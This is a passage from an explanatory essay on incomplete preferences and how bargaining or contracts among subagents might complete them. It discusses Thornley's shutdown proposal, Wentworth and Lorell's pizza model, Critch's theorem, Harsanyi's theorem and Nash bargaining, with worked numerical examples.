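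A completion of the agent's ranking of *outcomes* keeps every strict preference in that ranking, but it can still reverse the agent's preferences between *lotteries*. Suppose there is a vase worth (7, 7), as well as the egg at (10, 2) and the album at (2, 10). The agent has a gap between each pair. It prefers the vase to an even chance of the egg or the album, which is worth only (6, 6). If it fills its gaps by ranking the egg first, the album second and the vase last, it will prefer the even chance to the vase, because both possible prizes rank higher. By its present preferences, that is a mistake, so it has a reason to refuse this completion.

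The agent has no such reason to refuse every completion. If the new ranking comes from a weighted average of its two utility functions, anything that is better on both is still better on the average. The vase therefore always ranks above the even chance, and so above at least one of the other two prizes. For an agent with a set of utility functions, this argument is a reason to resist only those completions that reverse a preference all the functions share.

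The agent may have a stronger reason if it follows a further principle that Thornley expects of competent agents. Under this principle, an agent with no preference between some options prefers not to pay to change their probabilities. In his example, an ice cream shop gives away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel. You have no preference between the flavours, so you would not pay the server a dollar to make pistachio more likely. Now suppose someone offers to make you prefer pistachio. If you accept, you may start paying the dollar, which you regard as a waste today. If you can foresee this, you have a reason to refuse the offer even though it is free.

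The principle does not hold for every agent with preferential gaps. Suppose the wheel gives a 45% chance of the egg, a 45% chance of the album and a 10% chance of the vase. Its expected utility is 6.1 on both functions. For 50 cents, the agent can raise the chance of the vase to 90% and leave 5% for each of the others, which gives an expected utility of 6.9 before the fee and 6.4 after it. Paying is therefore better on both functions, although the agent has no preference between any two of the prizes. An agent that follows expected utility on each function must break the principle.

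Thornley defends the principle by asking why someone who would pay to bias the wheel on Tuesday was willing to spin it on Monday, when she could have chosen a flavour directly. The agent in this example can answer that it would not have spun the wheel on Monday, because it prefers to take the vase outright.

Thornley's own proposal avoids this particular conflict. He wants gaps that no improvement, however large, can close, so no option can be a good compromise between an early shutdown and a late one, as the vase was. An agent with a set of utility functions broad enough to produce such gaps would never prefer to pay for a different shutdown time. But it would not prefer to refuse either, because paying would rank higher on some of its functions. Thornley expects training to produce the refusal. An agent that bribes a barista for one of two identical cups of coffee, despite having no preference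 between them, is wasting its user's money, and training will tend to remove the habit.

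## How would contracts among subagents complete an agent's preferences?

An agent can also bind itself through a bargain among its parts. Suppose each of its utility functions belongs to a subagent. Two subagents that block each other's favourite trades might both do better if they agreed that each would sometimes give way. In *Why not subagents*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that subagents have an incentive to keep making such contracts until the agent as a whole acts as though it had a single utility function. If they are right, a capable agent's preferential gaps will tend to disappear.

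### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth had defended almost the opposite view four years earlier. He imagined a two-member committee that shares a pizza and swaps it for another only if neither member objects. One member likes pepperoni, the other likes mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. They will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both together. But they won't swap mushroom for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushroom, because the member who would lose their favorite topping vetoes the swap.

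Nobody can pump money out of this committee, because every swap it accepts leaves each member at least as well off. Wentworth also claimed that such committees can reproduce any ranking of finitely many options that contains no cycles, even if it leaves some pairs unranked. The smallest number of members needed is called the ranking's order dimension. He concluded that a group of subagents is often a better model of a person or a market than a single utility function.

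Wentworth was especially interested in markets, whose decisions can depend on who owns what. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives an example. The dialogue combines a public debate between Wentworth and the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, with a later conversation between Wentworth and Soares, but Soares makes all the replies to Wentworth. In the example, Alice and Bob own peppers (p) and mushrooms (m). Alice's utility is log p + ½ log m, and Bob's is ½ log p + log m, so Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. A mushroom costs 3 peppers. An outsider makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms.

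- If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she accepts, because her utility rises from 7.23 to 7.26.
- If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he refuses, because his utility would fall from 6.54 to 6.48.

(These figures correct an error in the dialogue's calculation.) The price is the same in both cases, so an outsider who knew only the price could not predict what the market would do.

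This did not trouble Soares, who thought it perfectly reasonable for a market to have preferences about who gets the goods as well as about the totals. Wentworth replied that a market with such preferences still passes up gains. For example, one offer would take 1 pepper from Alice and give Bob 2 mushrooms, and another would give Alice 3 peppers and take 2 mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would leave Alice with 2 more peppers and Bob with what he had.

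Soares replied that clever traders would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each one pepper better off. Alice and Bob could profit from some offers even without side payments. Suppose they know they will get one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other the amounts are reversed. If each vetoes any offer that would lose them money, they get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each gains almost $500,000 on average. As in the coin example, the parties do well only if they decide what to do on both branches together.

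Wentworth granted that this changed his view, but he still thought that many real systems behave like his committee. He said that the pancreas and the thalamus, for example, are not going to start making side deals over energy. Soares agreed, and said he was talking about systems clever enough to notice the gains. They now disagreed only about how much we can learn about more capable systems from weaker ones.

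### The pizza model

Wentworth returned to the subject over a year later, after Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem. In *Why not subagents*, John and David (named after Wentworth and Lorell) have to share a pizza. Their utilities are as follows:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
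| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

They start with one pizza and receive a few offers, say three, to swap whatever they have for a pizza with a randomly chosen topping. They accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. As a pair, they therefore prefer sausage to every other topping, every other topping to cheese, and pepperoni to mushroom. They have a gap between anchovy and mushroom, and another between anchovy and pepperoni.

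As with the egg and the album, we can't treat these gaps as ties, because mushroom would then have to equal pepperoni.

If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would welcome the overall change. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. The pair would then have complete preferences, ranking sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

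Whether both gain from this contract depends on how often each kind of offer comes. Suppose they sign before they know which pizza they will have. With probability 0.6 they will have mushroom and get one offer of anchovy, and with probability 0.4 they will have anchovy and get one offer of pepperoni.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
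|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Accept both trades | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Accept the first with probability 2/3 and the second always | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The plain contract helps both of them here, though it helps David much more. If we change the chances of mushroom and anchovy to 0.1 and 0.9, the contract hurts David, because he gives up anchovy far more often than he gains it.

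| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Accept both trades | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Accept the first always and the second with probability 1/9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

Wentworth and Lorell fix this by randomising. When John and David sign, a random draw determines whether each loses his veto, with probabilities set so that the overall chance of anchovy stays the same. The last row of each table shows the result, with a probability of 0.4 moved from mushroom to pepperoni in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Both gain because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

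Other contracts would also work. Let x be the probability that the pair swaps mushroom for anchovy, and y the probability that it swaps anchovy for pepperoni. John's expected gain is 2y − x and David's is 2x − y, so both gain whenever y is more than half of x and less than twice x. The contract that keeps the chance of anchovy fixed sets x equal to y. John and David can sign it without knowing how strongly either feels about anchovy, as long as both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

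The agreement has to bind them. In the first case, if they turn out to have mushroom and the draw has gone against John, he has to accept a topping that he likes less. He gains nothing on that occasion, so he would use his veto if he still had it. He benefits from the agreement because David would have made a concession if they had started with anchovy.

The random draw can also leave gaps in the pair's preferences. In the first case, John has a one-in-three chance of keeping his veto while David loses his. The pair then ranks pepperoni above both anchovy and mushroom but still has no preference between those two. Wentworth and Lorell count this as maximising a utility function, with anchovy and mushroom tied.

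### From three options to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell generalise the pizza example to a condition they call strong incompleteness. An agent's preferences are strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and some third option. The egg plus a dollar (A+), the egg (A) and the album (B) are an example, and so are pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy.

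This condition captures the insensitivity to small improvements that Gustafsson includes in his definition of a preferential gap. If the only options are the egg and the album, the agent's preferences are incomplete but not strongly so, and a single utility function that ranks the two equally would fit its choices. If A+ is also an option, no single utility function fits its choices.

Wentworth and Lorell add two preferences at random to improve a strongly incomplete agent's prospects. Let p be the probability of adding a preference for B over A, and q the probability of adding a preference for A+ over B. Let f(p, q) be the chance that the agent ends up with B, which rises with p, falls with q, and changes continuously with both. Without a contract, this chance is f(0, 0).

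1. Compare f(1, 1), the chance of B when the agent adds both preferences for certain, with f(0, 0).
2. If f(1, 1) is higher, set q to 1. With p at 0, the chance of B is below f(0, 0), and with p at 1 it is above. By the intermediate value theorem, some p in between makes the chance exactly f(0, 0).
3. If f(1, 1) is lower, set p to 1 and find a suitable q in the same way.

The agent then ends up with B as often as before, but with A less often and A+ more often. In the first pizza case, f(1, 1) is 0.6 and f(0, 0) is 0.4, so q is 1 and p is 2/3. In the second, f(1, 1) is 0.1 and f(0, 0) is 0.9, so p is 1 and q is 1/9.

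If the agent can later trade A or A+ for something else, changing how often it holds them also changes what it gets afterwards. Wentworth and Lorell expect these effects to be good on the whole, provided the subagents value each option partly for what they can trade it for.

The next step is to show that an agent whose preferences are not strongly incomplete has a utility function. Each option starts in its own group. Two groups are merged whenever the agent has no preference between any of the options in them, until no more can be merged. For any two remaining groups, the agent then prefers at least one option in one group to an option in the other.

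Suppose the agent prefers y, in one group, to x, in another, and let x′ be another member of x's group. If the agent had no preference between y and x′, its preferences would be strongly incomplete, because it would prefer y to x but have no preference between x′ and either of them. If it preferred x′ to y, it would also prefer x′ to x, which is impossible because they are in the same group. So it must prefer y to x′. Repeating this reasoning shows that the agent prefers everything in one group to everything in the other. We can therefore number the groups in order and use the numbers as utilities. These utilities record only the order of the options and don't yet determine how the agent should rank lotteries.

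Wentworth and Lorell combine the two results to conclude that preferences are stable only if a utility function can represent them. A strongly incomplete agent's preferences are unstable because it can always sign another contract that all its subagents prefer. If the subagents can sign any contract they like, the agent will reach stable preferences unless bargaining breaks down.

### Does the contract have to be a good one?

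A commenter doubted that balancing the chance of B was enough. Suppose the agent receives, on average, one offer to swap A for B and three offers to swap B for A+, and no other kinds of offer. On the commenter's reading, the contract would have the agent always accept the first kind and accept the second with probability one third. If one offer of each kind came, the agent would get from A to A+ only a third of the time and, the commenter said, would miss a sure gain the other two thirds.

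Wentworth replied that the argument shows only that some contract would improve a strongly incomplete agent's prospects, and hence that the agent's current behaviour is dominated. It doesn't rely on this contract being the best one, and if a better one exists, the subagents can sign that instead. It is also unclear whether the agent in the example misses a sure gain, because when it refuses A+ it keeps B, and it had no preference between those two before signing.

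The reply is fair, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they have not worked out which completion an agent with many gaps would end up with, and one of them wished in a comment that the argument were more constructive. Their argument depends on the claim that an improving contract exists as long as the preferences are strongly incomplete.

### When no improving contract exists

In a comment listing problems the essay left out, one of its authors concedes that the argument doesn't cover cases where an option has zero probability. Wentworth and Lorell treat this as minor, but it affects Thornley's decision tree, in which trading the egg (A) for the album (B) gives only a 50% chance of being offered A+ later.

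The agent's preferences in this tree are strongly incomplete. Under the veto rule, it keeps the egg (A) because the album (B) scores lower than the egg on the collector's function, so its chance of ending up with the album is zero. If it starts trading, it will sometimes get stuck with the album, so no contract can move any probability from A to A+ while keeping the chance of B at zero. The intermediate-value step fails because the chance of B starts at zero and cannot fall.

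No other contract helps either. With the illustrative utilities, keeping the egg is worth (10, 2), and trading it and then taking A+ if possible is worth (6.5, 6.5). Any agreement to trade some of the time is therefore worse for the collector than keeping the egg. Both subagents can prefer a contract to keeping the egg only when the chance of the later offer exceeds 8/9.

Now suppose that the subagents can sign a contract before they know what the agent will own. Half the time, the agent will start with the egg and have the same opportunities as before. The other half, it will start with the album and have a 50% chance of being able to trade it for A+.

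| Contract | A | B | A+ | Collector's function | Family function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% | 6 | 6 |
| Accept every trade | 0% | 50% | 50% | 6.5 | 6.5 |

In this version, the agent ends up with the album as often as before, and A+ completely replaces A. Each subagent gives something up in one starting position and gains something in the other. If the agent already knows that it owns the egg, the collector gains nothing by signing. So strong incompleteness alone does not guarantee that the subagents can improve on what they have. Whether they can also depends on when they sign the contract and on the range of situations the agent might be in.

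Wentworth expects zero probabilities to matter little in a larger world. That may well be true for an agent that is still very uncertain about its future, but it is less clear for one that has learned a lot about its situation.

### Choices that cannot be undone

Another commenter worried about trades that the agent cannot reverse. Suppose John would rather be free than in prison, and rather be in prison than dead. As a pair, he and David prefer "John free, David dead" to "John in prison, David dead". But they have a gap between each of these and "John dead, David alive", because each man vetoes giving up his life for the other. Their preferences are therefore strongly incomplete. To reach a better outcome as in the pizza model, the pair would have to go from "John in prison, David dead" to "John dead, David alive" and then to "John free, David dead", which would require bringing both men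 back to life.

A third commenter pointed out that an irreversible choice has zero chance of being followed by an offer to undo it. Since no such offer will ever come, the pair could be said to accept all of them, and its *trading policy* might then fit a utility function even though its preferences do not. Wentworth agreed that a weaker form of the argument survives, in which the pair can fill in the missing preference but is indifferent about doing so because the new preference will never affect what it does.

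This allows the preferences to still be called "complete", but the argument loses most of its force, because an agent that is indifferent about filling a gap has no incentive to fill it. Another participant suggested, however, that the subagents can sometimes get around irreversibility by trading in advance, such as by bargaining today over who will die tomorrow, since they cannot bargain over who is already dead.

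The first commenter doubted that such bargains would hold. In the example, John and David are slowly dying on a desert island, and a rescue boat may come with room for only one of them. The commenter expected that one would kill the other. Agreeing beforehand to toss a coin would be better for both than a fight that might kill them both, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement, so the contract is useful only if something can enforce it.

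### Short-sighted traders and far-sighted contracts

Wentworth and Lorell admit that their subagents are oddly inconsistent. While trading, the subagents consider only the pizza on offer and ignore what they could swap it for later, but before trading they are far-sighted enough to sign contracts that will benefit them only in later trades.

One solution is to suppose that the far-sighted party is a designer or a training process, though Thornley raises difficulties with this. The other is to let the subagents look ahead while they trade. If many vegetarians want to swap sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, John and David have good reason to value a mushroom pizza, even though neither likes it much, because they can trade it for a sausage pizza. Wentworth and Lorell propose replacing each subagent's utility for a topping with the value of having it, including what the subagent expects to get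 by trading it.

These values change over time. A mushroom pizza is worth less when little time is left to find a vegetarian, or when John and David learn that few vegetarians are coming. So Wentworth and Lorell expect the subagents would have to agree on a policy for how to act as things change, rather than on a fixed set of preferences.

A fixed ranking of the toppings settles every choice between anchovy and mushroom, but a policy might accept anchovy in one situation and refuse it in another, depending on how much time is left and what else might be on offer. Such a policy could prevent the loss without showing which topping the pair prefers, just as binding the agent to High in the coin example added no ranking of the prizes. The far-sighted version of the argument therefore gives more support to the claim that subagents will coordinate their choices than to the claim that they will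 fill the gaps in their preferences.

Thornley also replies that a far-sighted agent following his Caprice Rule already avoids the loss the contract is meant to prevent, so it has no reason to sign.

### The cost of making a deal

In the first pizza case, the balanced contract is worth 0.4 to each subagent, and in the second it is worth 0.1. If either subagent would lose more than that by negotiating and enforcing the contract, they won't sign it. One commenter added that subagents may care about the bargaining process itself, for example because they dislike haggling or object to settling matters by lottery. They might then prefer to leave the agent's preferences incomplete, even though a contract would bring better pizzas.

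If contracting has costs, some agents with preference gaps are stable because filling those gaps would gain them less than the contract costs. This result is weaker than the one Wentworth and Lorell state, but it would still be a problem for anyone who relied on large gaps, because an agent that loses a lot when its subagents block one another has a lot to gain from a contract.

Wentworth and Lorell see the costs of contracting as a business opportunity. Most economists deny that a single utility function can represent a whole market. If traders are missing possible gains, a third party could arrange the missing contracts and charge for the service. Wentworth and Lorell suspect that most of the work would be designing contracts whose benefits ordinary people could see. They conclude that either their model describes real markets or someone could profit by arranging these contracts. A third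 possibility is that arranging the contracts would cost more than they are worth, in which case the gaps would persist.

Another obstacle is that the subagents may not know each other's preferences. A commenter cited Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about a buyer and a seller who each know only what an item is worth to themselves. If neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both, no bargaining system can guarantee that every worthwhile sale goes through unless it forces someone to take part, rewards lying or relies on outside money. The buyer has a reason to understate the item's value to him and the seller has a reason to overstate its value to her, so they sometimes miss a deal that would have helped both.

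John and David might do the same, with David exaggerating how much he hates giving up anchovy in order to get better terms. But the theorem matters less if both know that they each prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They can then sign the contract that keeps the chance of anchovy fixed, which benefits both of them however strongly they feel, just as a buyer and seller can trade at a fixed price that is sure to suit both. Private information is a bigger problem when a subagent might be hiding the order of its preferences, or when there are so many options that nobody knows which swaps would help everyone.

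The commenter anticipated that subagents might use contracts that reveal private information only under agreed conditions, but expected such contracts to take a lot of resources. This seems a more serious problem for traders in a market than for the parts of a single mind, which may be unable to hide their preferences from one another. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the subagents have the same beliefs about which offers will come, which matters when the subagents bargain over lotteries.

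Even fully informed subagents have to choose among the contracts that would benefit them all. Wentworth pointed out to Soares that they can't just maximise their total utility, because the scale of each subagent's utility is arbitrary. Soares agreed and replied that we also need to know what each subagent thinks is fair. He suggests that when two people split a gain, each might expect a result halfway between the best and worst deals they could get. If the subagents have different ideas of fairness and refuse to compromise, bargaining can break down even though they would all have gained from a deal.

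### Gaps that do not come from vetoes

The contracts are attractive because the committee does badly without them, since its members use their vetoes. But an agent can have preferential gaps without behaving like that. Suppose it has A, and someone offers to swap A for B plus a dollar, and then B for A plus another dollar. A committee whose members each care a great deal about having A or B would veto the first swap and miss the chance to end up with A and two dollars. An agent that merely has a gap between A and B may accept both swaps without acting against any preference, and so get the two dollars without a contract.

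A critic of a related argument pointed out that even if we can model any agent with incomplete preferences as a committee, it does not follow that everything true of committees is true of the agent. The agent's preferences might be incomplete because it lacks the information or computing power to compare its options, and then it may contain no subagents to negotiate. One defender of Wentworth's original view agreed that he had meant the committee as a description of the agent's behaviour, not of its internal workings.

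Wentworth and Lorell's argument does not strictly require real subagents. In the first pizza case, having no contract is worth 1.6 and 1.8 on the two utility functions, while the balanced contract is worth 2.0 and 2.2. A single agent with both functions would prefer the contract, even if the functions only describe its mixed feelings about pizza. But the argument does require that the agent behave badly if it doesn't sign. Petersen makes this the test in reply to a similar suggestion, asking for a case in which the agent itself, and not just its negotiating subagents, strictly prefers a commitment to what it would have done under his rule. He thinks his results rule this out.

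The pizza model doesn't provide such a case. An agent that chose an undominated plan before it knew which pizza it would get might, for example, refuse anchovy if it had mushroom but accept pepperoni if it had anchovy. That plan is worth 2.4 to John and only 1.4 to David, but no contract would improve on it for both of them. Choosing the plan protects the agent without requiring it to rank anchovy against pepperoni on other occasions.

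A tendency to keep what one has can also reflect a real preference. One critic imagines a man who has no preference between the different children he might have. After one is born, someone with power over time offers him a small reward to go back and have a different child instead, and he refuses. On the committee model, his refusal looks like a missed gain, and it seems that he should have agreed in advance to accept. But such an agreement would horrify him, because it would commit him to erasing a child he loves. The natural reply is that replacing an existing child is a different outcome from having had another child to begin with, so the example involves no preferential gap once we describe the outcomes fully. That reply also implies that we can't infer a gap, or a profitable contract, just from seeing an agent refuse to swap in either direction.

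## Does bargaining over lotteries end in a single utility function?

Wentworth and Lorell's pizza contract makes both subagents better off, but we need a more general result to see where a long series of such contracts would end. If an agent can choose its plan at random, every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of the agent's utility functions. A weighted sum is itself a utility function that ranks every pair of options, so bargaining that removes every avoidable loss seems to end in complete preferences. This conclusion depends on how much the subagents settle in one bargain.

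### Why a coin toss matters

Suppose an agent has three options, worth (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3) on its two utility functions. None dominates another. With weights w and 1 − w on the two functions, the options score 3w, 1 and 3(1 − w). For (1, 1) to score highest, w would have to be both at most 1/3 and at least 2/3, which is impossible. So an agent that must pick one option outright can choose (1, 1), which is undominated, even though no such weighted sum ranks it highest.

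If the agent can toss a coin between (3, 0) and (0, 3), it can get (1.5, 1.5) in expectation, which is better than (1, 1) on both functions. We could still invent a single utility function that favours (1, 1), for example by scoring each outcome by the lower of its two numbers. But that function would also rank (1, 1) above the coin toss, even though the agent prefers the toss.

The general result rests on the same idea. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves it for a machine that serves two people, whose utility functions take the place of the subagents'. The machine may draw a random number at the start, use it to select a plan, and then follow that plan to the end. The proof has four steps:

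1. Plot every plan as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities on the two functions. Random choice between two plans gives every point on the line between them, so the available points form a polygon with no dents.
2. Take the point of an undominated plan. No other available point is at least as far up and at least as far to the right.
3. The polygon and the region up and to the right of this point are both convex and do not overlap, so we can draw a straight line between them through the point. No available plan lies above the line.
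4. A line of this kind joins all the points with the same weighted sum of the two utilities, for some pair of weights that are not negative. Every plan on or below the line has at most that sum, so the undominated plan maximises it.

With three or more functions, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The general term is a supporting hyperplane, and we can call its weights the supporting weights of the plan.

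The reverse holds if all the weights are positive, for the same reason as in Jaffray's procedure. It can fail if a weight is zero. With all the weight on the first function, (3, 0) ties with (3, 1), although (3, 1) dominates it. Critch's definition still counts (3, 0) as optimal, since it only excludes a plan when another is strictly better for both people. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) adopts the stricter definition, which excludes (3, 0), but states the result in the same words, so the reverse needs positive weights there. The difference is harmless when the agent has finitely many plans to mix, because each undominated plan then maximizes the weighted sum for some weights that are all positive.

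### What Harsanyi's theorem assumes

John Harsanyi published a related result in 1955. He considered a group of people and a social planner who all follow expected utility theory. If the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in the group is, the planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's own proof contains a mistake, which later authors repaired in various ways. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) stresses that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem are the same in every state and under every policy.

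Harsanyi assumes that the planner already has complete preferences between lotteries, so his theorem doesn't prove that subagents who respect unanimity must end up with one utility function. Without that assumption, the planner could prefer one lottery to another when everyone does and leave every other pair unranked. This rule respects unanimity, and it is how an agent with a set of utility functions ranks lotteries.

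*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) proves a version of the theorem that allows both individual and group preferences to be incomplete. The group's ranking still comes from adding up representations of the individual rankings, but the values of these representations can be only partly ordered, so some pairs of options may remain unranked. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) continues a line of work in which each member starts with a set of utility functions.

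Harsanyi's theorem therefore describes the completions available to an agent that follows expected utility and respects its subagents' unanimous preferences, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to adopt one. Critch's result is the better basis for arguing that bargaining produces complete preferences, because it doesn't assume the agent already has them. However, it guarantees weights for each undominated plan separately, so two plans for different problems may have different weights.

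### One exchange rate for every trade-off

An agent that trades off the two functions at inconsistent rates can end up with a dominated plan, which pushes it towards a single weighting. Suppose two offers are equally likely, and each would raise the first function by 1. The agent accepts the one that lowers the second function by 3 and refuses the one that lowers it by 2. If it reversed both decisions, its expected gain on the first function would be the same and its expected loss on the second would be smaller, so its plan is dominated.

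The same reasoning applies to any pair of offers that a plan covers. If the offers are not equally likely, the agent can randomise to even them out. For example, if the accepted offer has a probability of 0.1 and the refused one 0.4, the agent can instead refuse the former and accept the latter a quarter of the time. So an undominated plan has a cut-off, which is a limit on the loss on the second function per unit gained on the first. Under the plan, the agent accepts every chance to raise the first function at a loss below this cut-off and refuses every chance at a loss above it. A weight of w on the first function corresponds to a cut-off of w/(1 − w).

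In the coin example, taking (4, 0) rather than (0, 1) on heads gives up 1/4 unit of the second function for each unit gained in the first. Taking (1, 0) rather than (0, 4) on tails gives up 4 units for each unit gained. High includes the first trade but not the second, so its cut-off can be anywhere from 1/4 to 4, which is why the weights that support it run from 0.2 to 0.8. Low includes only the second trade, which no cut-off allows because that trade gives up more per unit gained than the first.

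More offers narrow the range of weights. If the agent's plan also accepts a trade at a price of 1 and refuses one at a price of 2, only weights between 1/2 and 2/3 remain. An agent that plans for offers at many prices will have hardly any freedom left, and its choices across gaps will look like those of an agent with one utility function. If the plan covers only a few different trade-offs, the agent can avoid dominated plans with a wide range of weights.

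The argument does not require perfect bargaining. Suppose the subagents stop negotiating once no available plan would give each of them more than some small amount c, perhaps because making another contract would use up a gain of that size. We can then draw the line through the point that is c higher than the agent's plan on both functions, so the plan comes within c of maximising some weighted sum. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves a related result for Harsanyi's theorem: if unanimity fails only slightly, the resulting preferences approximately follow a weighted sum.

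### Separate bargains against a joint bargain

A bargaining rule has to select one of the undominated plans. The best-known rule, John Nash's, starts from a disagreement point, which is what each party would get without a deal, and picks the plan with the highest product of the parties' gains over that point. Multiplying one party's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the choice of plan doesn't depend on the scale of any party's utilities.

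Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply Nash's rule to the parts of one person, which are the moral theories she is unsure about. Each theory has as much bargaining power as she has confidence in it. We can apply the same rule to subagents by giving them equal power.

If the disagreement point in the coin example is (0, 0), Nash's rule selects High. In a second problem, the agent can have (10, 0), (0, 1) or any lottery between them. If t is the chance of (10, 0), the lottery is worth (10t, 1 − t). The product 10t(1 − t) is highest when t is one half, so the bargain is a fair coin toss worth (5, 0.5). The only weight on the first function that makes this toss optimal is 1/11, at which (10, 0) and (0, 1) tie. With any more weight on the first function, (10, 0) is strictly best, and with any less, (0, 1) is.

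Nash's rule always implies weights inversely proportional to the parties' gains. When the product of the gains is at its highest, a small move towards another available plan cannot raise it, so the percentage changes in the two gains can't add up to more than zero. Equivalently, no available plan has a higher sum than the chosen one when we divide each party's utility by that party's gain from the bargain. The gains of 5 and 0.5 in the second problem therefore give weights in the ratio 1 to 10, and the equal gains in the coin example give equal weights.

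Suppose the agent will face one of the two problems, each with probability one half. The subagents could bargain over each problem separately or over both together.

| Agreement | Coin example | Second problem | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Nash bargains | (2, 2) | (5, 0.5) | (3.5, 1.25) |
| A joint bargain | (0, 2.5) | (10, 0) | (5, 1.25) |
| The same with a 10% chance of (0, 1) in the second problem | (0, 2.5) | (9, 0.1) | (4.5, 1.3) |

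The joint bargain selects the option that is best by the second utility function in the coin example and the option that is best by the first in the second problem. This makes the first subagent much better off without making the second worse off, and the slight change in the last row makes both better off.

Each bargain is undominated in its own problem, but together they are dominated because they use different exchange rates. One requires a weight between 0.2 and 0.8 and the other a weight of 1/11, so no single weight supports both. The mistake resembles the one in Low, which also combines two choices that are reasonable by themselves. Here the subagents coordinated within each problem but not between the problems.

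An agent that struck a single bargain over all the decision problems it foresaw would avoid this. Its plan would maximise one weighted sum across those problems, so in them it would act as if it had one utility function, apart from how it broke ties. An agent whose subagents bargain afresh in each problem need not act this way. For example, if (10, 0) is improved to (11, 0), Nash's rule still prescribes a fair coin toss, whereas an agent with a fixed weight of 1/11 would now choose (11, 0) every time. Separate bargains thus preserve the insensitivity to small improvements that is typical of a preferential gap, but they also lead to the losses in the table.

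### Jenny's two decisions

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which separate bargains do even worse. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters most, and common-sense morality, on which not killing matters most. The first number in each pair is the combination's value on the utilitarian theory, and the second is its value on common-sense morality.

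| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, with each theory's worst result as the disagreement point, Jenny tosses a fair coin both times. All four combinations are then equally likely, and their expected value is (0, 0). If the theories bargain over both decisions together, each concedes the decision in which it has less at stake, so Jenny lets two die and reduces extinction risk.

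Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a serious defect in Nash's rule. Nobody can consider all the decisions of a lifetime at once, and there is no privileged way to divide them into smaller problems, so a usable rule should give much the same answer however we divide them. Maximising a weighted sum does this as long as the weights stay fixed and the decisions do not affect each other's value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that some version of that approach is better than bargaining.

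Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, are more favourable to bargaining among the theories a person is unsure about. They describe a donor torn between a theory on which creating more people is good and one on which it is bad. If each theory controls half her money, one half pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the two cancel out. Spending it all on bed nets against malaria would have been better according to both theories. Giving subagents separate budgets can therefore be as wasteful as giving them vetoes. Kaczmarek and colleagues also find it plausible that, over a sequence of choices, each choice should go mainly to the theory for which it has higher stakes than the others. The joint bargains above follow this pattern.

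### Which weights?

Joint bargaining requires the subagents to use one set of weights but does not determine which set. If they consider the coin example and the second problem together, each range of weights supports a different plan.

| Weight on the first function | Coin example | Second problem | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/11 | (0, 2.5) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.75) |
| 1/11 to 0.2 | (0, 2.5) | (10, 0) | (5, 1.25) |
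| 0.2 to 0.8 | (2, 2) | (10, 0) | (6, 1) |
| Above 0.8 | (2.5, 0) | (10, 0) | (6.25, 0) |

None of these plans dominates another, so the subagents cannot choose between them by looking for shared gains. Nash's rule selects (5, 1.25) if the disagreement point is (0, 0). If the subagents would otherwise fall back on separate bargains, the disagreement point is (3.5, 1.25) and the rule selects (4.25, 1.325), which they reach by taking (0, 2.5) in the coin example and an 85% chance of (10, 0) in the second problem. Equal weights would lead to (6, 1), but the second subagent would do better with separate bargains.

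When people bargain, the disagreement point is what would happen if talks broke down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the parts of a single agent bargain only metaphorically, so there may be no corresponding fact about them. They suggest several substitutes, such as doing nothing, the worst available result for each part, or a lottery that picks one part to decide everything.

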